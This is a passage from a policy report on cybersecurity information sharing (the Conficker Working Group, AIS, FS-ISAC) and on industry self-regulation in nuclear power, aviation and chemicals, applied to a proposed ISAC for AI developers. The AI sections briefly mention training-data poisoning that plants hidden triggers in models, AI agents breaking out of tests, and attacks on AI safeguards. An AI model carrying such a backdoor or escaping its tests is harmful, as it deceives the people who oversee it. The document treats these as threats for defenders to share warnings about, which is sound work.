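2. Every infected computer tried to contact those domains.
3. If the worm's author had registered any of them, the computer could download new instructions from it.

Researchers analyzed the worm's code and copied the formula, so they could work out each day's domain names in advance. If defenders registered all of them first, infected computers would contact the defenders' servers instead of the author's.

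The security firm FireEye had tried this against another botnet, Srizbi, in 2008. After about two weeks it could no longer afford to continue, and the attackers regained control. The Conficker Working Group succeeded for much longer because its members included the organisations that run the domain name system. Microsoft, antivirus firms and academic researchers worked with ICANN, which coordinates the system worldwide, and with the companies that run domains such as .com and .org. ICANN waived its fees, and most of the firms that register domains charged the group nothing.

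The waiver was essential because, at $7 each, registering 250 names a day would have cost about $640,000 a year. The author then released a version that generated 50,000 names a day, which would have raised the annual cost to about $128 million. Those names were spread across the national domains of more than 100 countries, and the group had less than three weeks to persuade the domains' operators to help. Most agreed. The operators of China's domain had already joined the effort against the earlier versions, acting quickly after a public holiday ended.

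On 1 April 2009, the day the new version began using its longer list, the group blocked every name. Human error had let two or three names through in March, and nearly a million computers upgraded to the new version despite the group's efforts. Even a very good defence of this kind will eventually fail against a persistent attacker. If the group had blocked each name with 99.99% reliability, an attacker using 250 names a day would have had about a 90% chance of getting at least one through within 90 days.

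Members regard keeping the author from controlling the botnet as their biggest success. The claim is fair for the older versions, which made up most of the infections. But computers with the new version could also pass updates directly to one another. On 8 April the author used this method to install other malicious programs, including fake security software, and work on domain names could not have stopped it.

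The working group failed to clean the infected machines. At least five million were still infected when the Rendon Group finished its study in June 2010, and members described this part of the work as an "absolute failure" or close to it. Cleaning the machines required action by millions of owners, whereas blocking domains required the consent of perhaps 120 organisations. Some owners had counterfeit copies of Windows that could not receive the patch. Internet providers could have warned the owners, but the working group contacted providers haphazardly through personal acquaintances. It also never identified the worm's author, although Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward.

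Governments did little to help. An FBI agent attended the founding meeting, and police from several countries later followed the group's mailing lists, but their agencies did not formally contribute. One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Most of those who commented said that information went to the government and none came back. These criticisms are a little harsh, because federal money paid for some of the best early analysis of the worm. Route Fifty (2011) lists the FBI and DHS among the group's members, but a membership list reveals little about who did the work.

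Many participants had other full-time jobs and fought Conficker at night and on weekends. They told the Rendon Group that they had not prepared for a long campaign and that burnout became a serious problem. They recommended two or three paid staff for future groups, mainly to track tasks and priorities.

### Who is responsible for national security?

Madeline Carr's article *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies* (2016) offers an explanation for some of these failures. She examined British and American policy and found that each side expected the other to take responsibility. Governments described privately owned power grids and banks as vital to national security but were reluctant to claim the authority to oversee their defences. The owners treated security as a business cost and were not inclined to accept responsibility or liability for protecting the country.

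In *Public-Private Partnerships are no silver bullet* (2009), Myriam Dunn Cavelty and Manuel Suter question whether "partnership" is the right model. Close partnerships depend on trust and shared interests, which are hard to maintain among the thousands of firms that run critical infrastructure. Dunn Cavelty and Suter suggest that governments should instead encourage networks of firms that mostly organise themselves. Governments would coordinate those networks, give them incentives and make sure that important tasks get done.

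AIS fits Carr's account well. Officials built a channel and waited for companies to share information through it, but many companies took what was useful and left others to contribute. The clean-up after Conficker fits too, since Microsoft, the internet providers and governments all thought that cleaning the infected machines was not their job.

Other parts of the record are harder to reconcile with Carr's argument. The people who fought the Conficker worm took responsibility for blocking it, though no government had asked them to. They had some commercial motives, such as publicity and useful data, but they also worked many unpaid hours. FS-ISAC's members also accept some responsibility for one another, but they work under supervisors who have the authority that governments elsewhere are reluctant to claim, so this case supports Carr's diagnosis more than it contradicts it.

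The response to Conficker is the strongest evidence for Dunn Cavelty and Suter's approach. A self-organised network found a solution faster than any ministry probably would have, and it split into specialist groups when its main mailing list passed 300 people. But nobody did the government's part. The network could not force anyone to do unattractive work, and the clean-up was the least attractive work. AIS is weaker evidence for their approach, because CISA had a coordinating role but performed it badly, and a network needs a competent coordinator as much as a partnership does.

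### What nobody can count

Every success described here is uncertain, because nobody can observe the attacks that would otherwise have happened. Conficker's author, for example, might never have planned a serious attack. Better information sharing can also increase the number of recorded attacks, because firms that watch for attacks together will notice more of them.

Comparing members of an information-sharing group with non-members does not show whether membership prevents attacks. If FS-ISAC's members suffered half as many successful attacks as other financial firms of the same size, membership might not be the reason, because firms that join probably also spend more on security. A fairer test would admit applicants in random order and compare those who joined early with those still waiting. That would be easy to arrange for a free service such as AIS, but making applicants wait would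 be hard to justify in an emergency.

The record is also skewed towards successes, because organisers have good reason to publicise them and firms to keep quiet about warnings they ignored. Even the Conficker study, which is unusually frank, relies on 15 participants who also reviewed the draft. Independent reviews help, but the United States now has fewer of them. In January 2025 DHS dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

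For these reasons, failures are more informative than successes. An inspector general can count the participants who left AIS, and researchers could count the machines still infected with Conficker.

### An ISAC for AI developers

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC led by DHS. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also recommend one, through which frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. They are particularly concerned about attackers who secretly alter a model, for example by placing malicious text where developers collect training data. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of widely different sizes.

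Developers who gather data from the same public websites are exposed to the same planted documents, much as banks depend on the same payment systems. If one developer found the documents, a warning could let the others remove them before their next training run. AI developers fit the FS-ISAC model better than the water industry does because they share this exposure and have money and skilled security staff.

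The two-way exchange addresses the Conficker group's main complaint, but it may be difficult because much of what agencies know about foreign hackers is secret. According to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, CISA stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 because it judged that their successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff. Officials also had trouble moving indicators from classified systems to ordinary ones, and declassified warnings often arrived without context. An AI-ISAC would have an easier task than AIS in one respect, since officials would need to give security clearances to staff at only a few developers.

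A small membership has its own risks. AIS lost most of its indicators when one agency left, and an AI-ISAC with six large members could be just as vulnerable if one of them quarrelled with the government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon in March 2026. Such a small group would also exclude most developers of open-weight models. China's cooperation against the Conficker worm is a modest precedent for including foreign organisations, though nobody had to reveal commercial secrets in that case.

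American developers already exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. An AI-ISAC would be worth setting up only if it added something the Forum lacks, such as government intelligence or a way to get warnings to hospitals and utilities. It would also need some check on free-riding. Publishing how many members contributed each quarter would expose free-riding without revealing any attack. A better measure would be how long other developers take to block an attacker after the first developer does, because that is closer to measuring the effect of sharing.

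In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most to secure AI. The experts ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. They ranked public-private partnerships, in which governments and AI developers would jointly pay for security that no single company could justify, sixth for importance. Several contributors to the paper work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from such partnerships. RAND, a research organisation that co-wrote the paper, had independent reviewers check it for bias. The rankings are informed opinions and cannot show that sharing works.

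Joint investment would help pay for defences, which an ISAC cannot do by sharing information. The Conficker group had plenty of information about infected computers, but nobody had both the money and the responsibility to clean them. Similarly, a developer may know how a foreign intelligence service could steal its model and still be unwilling to pay for the strongest protection. Public money could fund that protection, although the government would be subsidising some very rich companies and should ask for something in return, such as the right to inspect the work.

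Banerjee and Aarne also want intelligence agencies to stage mock attacks on developers' systems and private specialists to try to corrupt the developers' models. These exercises resemble the tests that the Bank of England runs on banks. They are also easier to evaluate than an ISAC, because they show whether the testers can get in, and a second test can show whether the developer fixed the problem.

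The proposals that give DHS the leading role would depend on its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which has less capacity than it did. CISA had about 3,300 employees at the start of 2025 and lost roughly a third of them that year. In September 2025 it also stopped funding the ISAC for state and local governments, which then had to rely on membership fees. Small counties that cannot pay must now do without the service or find help elsewhere.

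Nobody has measured what the cuts did to the country's defences. Fewer staff must make it harder to recruit participants and add context to warnings, both of which CISA's inspectors had been asking for since 2020. But AIS lost most of its participants before the cuts, so restoring the staff would not be enough to make a new centre work. Developers could run an AI-ISAC themselves, with a few officials attached, which would make it less dependent on CISA's budget. But the developers would then control which warnings reached their smaller competitors and the organisations that their models had harmed.

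## When has cooperation worked in other hazardous industries?

Older hazardous industries offer better evidence about when cooperation works than cybersecurity does, because officials can count reactor shutdowns, plane crashes and tonnes of toxic waste, but nobody can count the cyberattacks that a warning prevented. American nuclear operators, airlines and chemical companies all set up joint safety schemes, mostly in response to accidents. Nuclear power and aviation have since become much safer, though cooperation was only one of several causes. Chemical companies that joined their industry's scheme did not cut pollution any faster than those that stayed out.

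### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, because obeying the regulator's rules was not enough. Later that year, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They fund it, and their chief executives make up its board. It has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an interview with an INPO executive.

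INPO relies mainly on peer inspection. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* and Gallier describe the process:

1. A team of about 20, some of them borrowed from other utilities, inspects each plant every two years. A visit takes five to six weeks.
2. The inspectors write down where the plant falls short of INPO's standards and why, and INPO works with the plant to close the gaps.
3. INPO gives the plant a confidential grade.
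4. The utilities' chief executives learn every plant's grade at a conference.

An executive whose nuclear plant does badly has to face a room of people who run similar plants. Claims Journal (2010) reported that Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, called the involvement of chief executives "the key to the success of INPO", the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, explains why companies accept this treatment. After Three Mile Island, they feared that another serious accident at any American plant could turn the public against all of them, so even a well-run utility had a stake in how the worst one behaved.

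The companies share financial risk too. The Price-Anderson Act requires every US reactor owner to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now well over $100 million per reactor. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the official regulator, thinks this mutual liability prompted the utilities to set up INPO. He adds that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance.

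GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that the utilities' own insurer, which covers property damage and replacement power, receives INPO's inspection reports. Plants with better INPO grades are often said to pay lower premiums, but GAO did not examine premiums, so the strength of that incentive is unclear.

INPO also has the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that can fine or close plants. Rees called this threat a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a harsh assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives left the following year. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without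 Sanctions* (2000) reports that INPO has twice chosen to give the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

A year after the Three Mile Island accident, American reactors ran about 60% of the time, and by the late 2000s they ran more than 90% of the time. This measures reliability rather than safety, but the two are connected because many unplanned shutdowns start with a fault or an operator's mistake.

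INPO isn't the only reason American reactors improved. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979, and owners closed some poorly performing plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that reactors also ran more after electricity markets opened to competition and specialist companies bought up plants. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members.

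Peer inspection has also missed serious dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage as it developed.

### What INPO's secrecy costs the public

INPO officials told GAO that publishing their reports would make plant staff less candid. They also said that a company worried about bad publicity would aim only to meet the legal requirements. Their argument seems plausible. The courts have let the NRC keep the reports confidential, but people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade.

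The arrangement also led the NRC to publish less. In about 12 cases over two years, NRC staff dropped a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One of the dropped notices concerned a type of pressure-relief valve that three plants had set incorrectly. The NRC issued about 180 notices in the same period, so roughly one notice in 16 did not reach the public. The loss was limited because plants still had to report the underlying events to the NRC, which published those reports. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

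GAO found no evidence that, by 1991, the NRC was replacing its own inspections with INPO's evaluations. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of management inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. Those inspections had also helped the NRC judge how effective INPO was. A regulator that cuts its own inspections for this reason may find it harder to notice when the private inspectors start doing a poor job.

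### Airline pilots who report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport misunderstood its instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, the US space agency, took over the collection of reports. NASA knows a lot about aviation and has no power to punish a pilot. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works as follows:

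1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a report, with their name on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report, call the sender if they need more detail, and return the strip as dated proof of reporting.
3. They remove details that could identify the sender before adding a report to a public database.
4. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

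The FAA promises not to use a report as evidence against the person who sent it. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

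The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives about 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that people trust it. The number of crashes it has prevented is harder to estimate. The reports show how mistakes happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

The FAA later set up its own protected reporting schemes. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew that landed on a taxiway in 2017 and voluntarily reported it. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the pilots had seen only the taxiway lights. If the FAA had only sought to punish the crew, it might have taken longer to learn about the box.

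### How airlines choose safety fixes together

The FAA and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997. That year, two national commissions called for an 80% cut in the accident rate by 2007, according to a 2000 GAO report. CAST looks for hazards in data pooled from across the industry and develops fixes, which airlines adopt voluntarily. By 2018, its members had adopted more than 100 of these fixes. The companies that contributed data ran 99% of US commercial airline operations.

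One fix concerned the alarms that warn pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that some alarms went off when there was no danger, so pilots were learning to ignore them. Analysts worked out what triggered the false alarms, CAST developed two remedies, and reports of such alarms fell.

An airline can decline a fix, but FAA inspectors check whether it has considered the risk and can monitor the airline more closely if it has not. The FAA can also ground an airline that is unwilling or unable to obey the law.

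CAST's best-known result is an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US commercial flight between 1998 and 2008. An account of the FAA's methods published by NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, attributes the whole fall to CAST, but the FAA's own 2018 page also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

Flying was already getting safer long before CAST existed. A study reported by Werfelman (2024) found that the risk to passengers had halved every decade for five decades. Worldwide, the risk fell from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to ScienceBlog's *Airline safety continues to improve, new MIT study shows*. The US risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, to about a third of what it would have been if it had only halved. CAST may have contributed to that difference, but so may other changes that made US flying safer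 in those years.

The result is also based on very few crashes. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) puts the total fatality risk for those 23 years at 13.9 "full planeload equivalents". Each crash counts as the fraction of people on board who were killed, so a crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5. The average is about 0.6 a year, so one bad crash can change the trend, and the result depends heavily on the choice of start and end dates.

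In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that official data from roughly the previous three years included more than 15,000 close approaches between airliners and helicopters near that airport, but nobody had acted on these warnings in time.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

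Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to run a programme to reduce waste, for example, but could choose its own target. Each company also assessed its own progress. One board member described the approach as gentle, with no tough enforcement behind it. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

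King and Lenox tested the programme using the reports that American factories must file on their toxic emissions. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Their method had four steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each type of chemical business and each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit.
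3. They scored each plant on whether it emitted more or less than that, and combined the scores of each company's plants.
4. They compared how much members and non-members improved from one year to the next.

This method does not rate a plant as badly run just because it is large. A plant that emits 130 units when 100 would be normal scores badly, while a bigger plant that emits 900 when 1,000 would be normal scores well.

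The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in the same business. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. A second test, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, found no significant effect either way, but it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period and could easily have missed an effect. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to claim that the programme made members worse, but neither test suggests that it helped.

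The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Its progress sped up after 1990, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have led campaigners and officials to put more pressure on the companies outside it.

They blame the members' record on opportunism. A dirty company could adopt the codes on paper and benefit from the programme's reputation, because outsiders couldn't tell it from a clean member. The members were also protecting their shared reputation rather than the air and water, and an association can improve a reputation through advertising. Cunningham (1994) had already warned in *Policing Pollution* of collective action problems in the programme.

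A larger study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found worse results. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants in the study was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out nearly four years of that decline.

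The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimates by one method that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Another method gave 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

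These results are compatible because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. Companies may cooperate sincerely when safety also saves them money, and otherwise do little more than sign up.

### What outside certification changed

Responsible Care had trouble convincing outsiders. In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about safety and environmental policies that the programme required them to make public. About 19 plants answered all nine, based on the percentages in Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014). The chemical industry's association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. Since 2005 it has required members to be certified by an independent auditor every three years.

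Third-party certification, the obvious remedy for the problem that King and Lenox identified, has had disappointing results. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

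A likely reason is that auditors certify a company's management practices, and a company with excellent procedures can still pollute. Regulations had also caught up with the programme by then, so certification may have had less left to improve. A study can miss a small benefit, particularly for rare events such as accidents, but a large one should have shown up.

Andrew King was later more hopeful in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. He said the industry had changed the programme's leadership, introduced outside verification and designed a way to discipline members. He also cited research suggesting that members had become more likely to use management systems that reduced toxic waste. The 2018 and 2019 studies are better evidence on certification because they measured emissions and accidents before and after it became compulsory.

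### Which conditions seem to matter

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who can see how a company behaves and gain nothing by protecting it. Experience in the three industries suggests that cooperation depends on this and several other conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Aviation | Chemicals | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's failure hurts the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
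| Outcomes that outsiders can measure | Shutdowns | Deaths | Emissions, accidents | Weak |
| Independent recipient for reports | No | NASA | No | Moderate, from one case |
| Credible sanction | NRC can close a plant | FAA can ground an airline | Expulsion, long unused | Moderate |
| Public officials with technical skill | Inspectors at every plant | Inspectors who see airline data | Little role in the programme | Moderate |

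Companies probably start self-regulation schemes because an accident at one company can hurt them all. Nash studied trade associations' environmental codes and found that they appear in industries the public distrusts or considers dangerous. But chemical companies shared the damage from Bhopal and still neglected their codes. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free-riding among the problems with such schemes.

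American chemical plants produced unusually good public data, but that did not make Responsible Care succeed either. The data did allow King and Lenox to discover the problem, and without it the association could have gone on claiming success.

The argument for having an independent body receive reports is based on the FAA's decision to hand that role to NASA, and it is strongest when individuals are reporting their own mistakes. INPO has done well without an independent recipient, but its member companies cannot realistically leave.

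Of the five conditions, a credible sanction has the most support, because the nuclear and aviation schemes had one and Responsible Care did not. But the fall in chemical accidents suggests that companies sometimes improve without one. The effect of technical skill is hard to separate from that of sanctions, since the NRC and FAA supply both. Three industries are too few to establish how much each condition matters, especially when they also differ in technology, competition and public fear.

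### Do the comparisons hold for AI?

Having few leading AI developers makes peer pressure easier to apply. Six companies signed the White House Accord, while the NRC has listed 27 members for INPO. The six chief executives could easily meet once a year to hear one another's grades.

AI developers would be less willing to help one another, though. Most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so one utility's bad grade did not win customers for another, whereas an AI developer could use a rival's bad grade to sell its own model. INPO has a similar difficulty with companies designing new reactors. Gallier reports that they guard their intellectual property, and INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements just to talk to some of them. It has hardly spoken to others, many of which design very small reactors.

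AI developers are somewhat exposed to one another's failures, since the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers several of them. But the US government's export directive in June applied only to Anthropic.

Cristian Trout defends the nuclear comparison in a 2024 paper on liability and insurance for catastrophic AI losses. He would make developers strictly liable for such losses up to a limit and require them to insure that liability. He expects insurers to monitor developers and press for stricter rules, as he argues they did in nuclear power. If six developers insured one another equally, a $6 billion loss would cost each $1 billion, giving each a strong reason to inspect the others. Insurers would still have to set premiums without a record of past catastrophes, as nuclear insurers had to.

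A more serious difference is how fast AI capabilities change. INPO inspects a plant every two years. In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold between two inspections. Findings about any one model would soon be out of date, so inspectors would have to look at a developer's monitoring and staff more or less continuously.

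Unlike equipment failures at a nuclear plant, attacks on AI safeguards are also deliberate, and criminals may look for the developer with the weakest ones. Airlines can publish almost everything they learn about a faulty alarm, but a detailed report on a failed AI safeguard could teach others how to defeat it. This risk strengthens INPO's argument for confidentiality.

There is no agreed way to measure an AI model's safety. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a model's answer is dangerous depends on who asks and why, information the model often lacks. They were not writing about INPO, but if they are right, inspectors cannot grade a model as they would a reactor. Inspectors could still measure how often agents break out of tests, or how long a developer takes to notice. INPO also needed time to standardise its figures.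 The plants that it and its international partner in Atlanta oversee did not all report the same data until about 2023.

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a 2023 Chatham House article, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argue mainly against an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency oversees governments' nuclear activities, so their criticism applies less directly to inspections among companies.

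Such a club could also include foreign developers. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded after the Chernobyl disaster, reviews plants around the world. It gives each a confidential rating, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). INPO's staff visit a Chinese plant several times a year. Open-weight models are a harder problem because inspectors cannot revisit every downloaded copy as they can a reactor.

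Oil companies have tried to copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, the national commission asked whether the industry could create a similar body to supplement government oversight, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The commission warned against giving the job to the American Petroleum Institute, because the institute also lobbied for the industry. The institute still set up its Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. The proposal for AI companies to run their own safety body, described by the Council on Foreign Relations, carries the same risk of a conflict of interest.

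Responsible Care is the most worrying precedent for the White House Accord, which also relies on outside auditors and voluntary membership. An auditor who confirms that a developer has procedures may tell the public little about whether its AI agents attack fewer outsiders. The difference between pollution and accidents also suggests that developers will cooperate more readily to prevent theft of their models than to prevent harm their models do to others.

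ASRS looks easier to copy. An engineer could report a near miss without waiting for a common safety measure or for rival companies to trust one another. The reports would have to go to a body that understands AI and cannot punish anyone. CAISI has the expertise, but engineers might hesitate to confide in it while its staff report informally to the White House.
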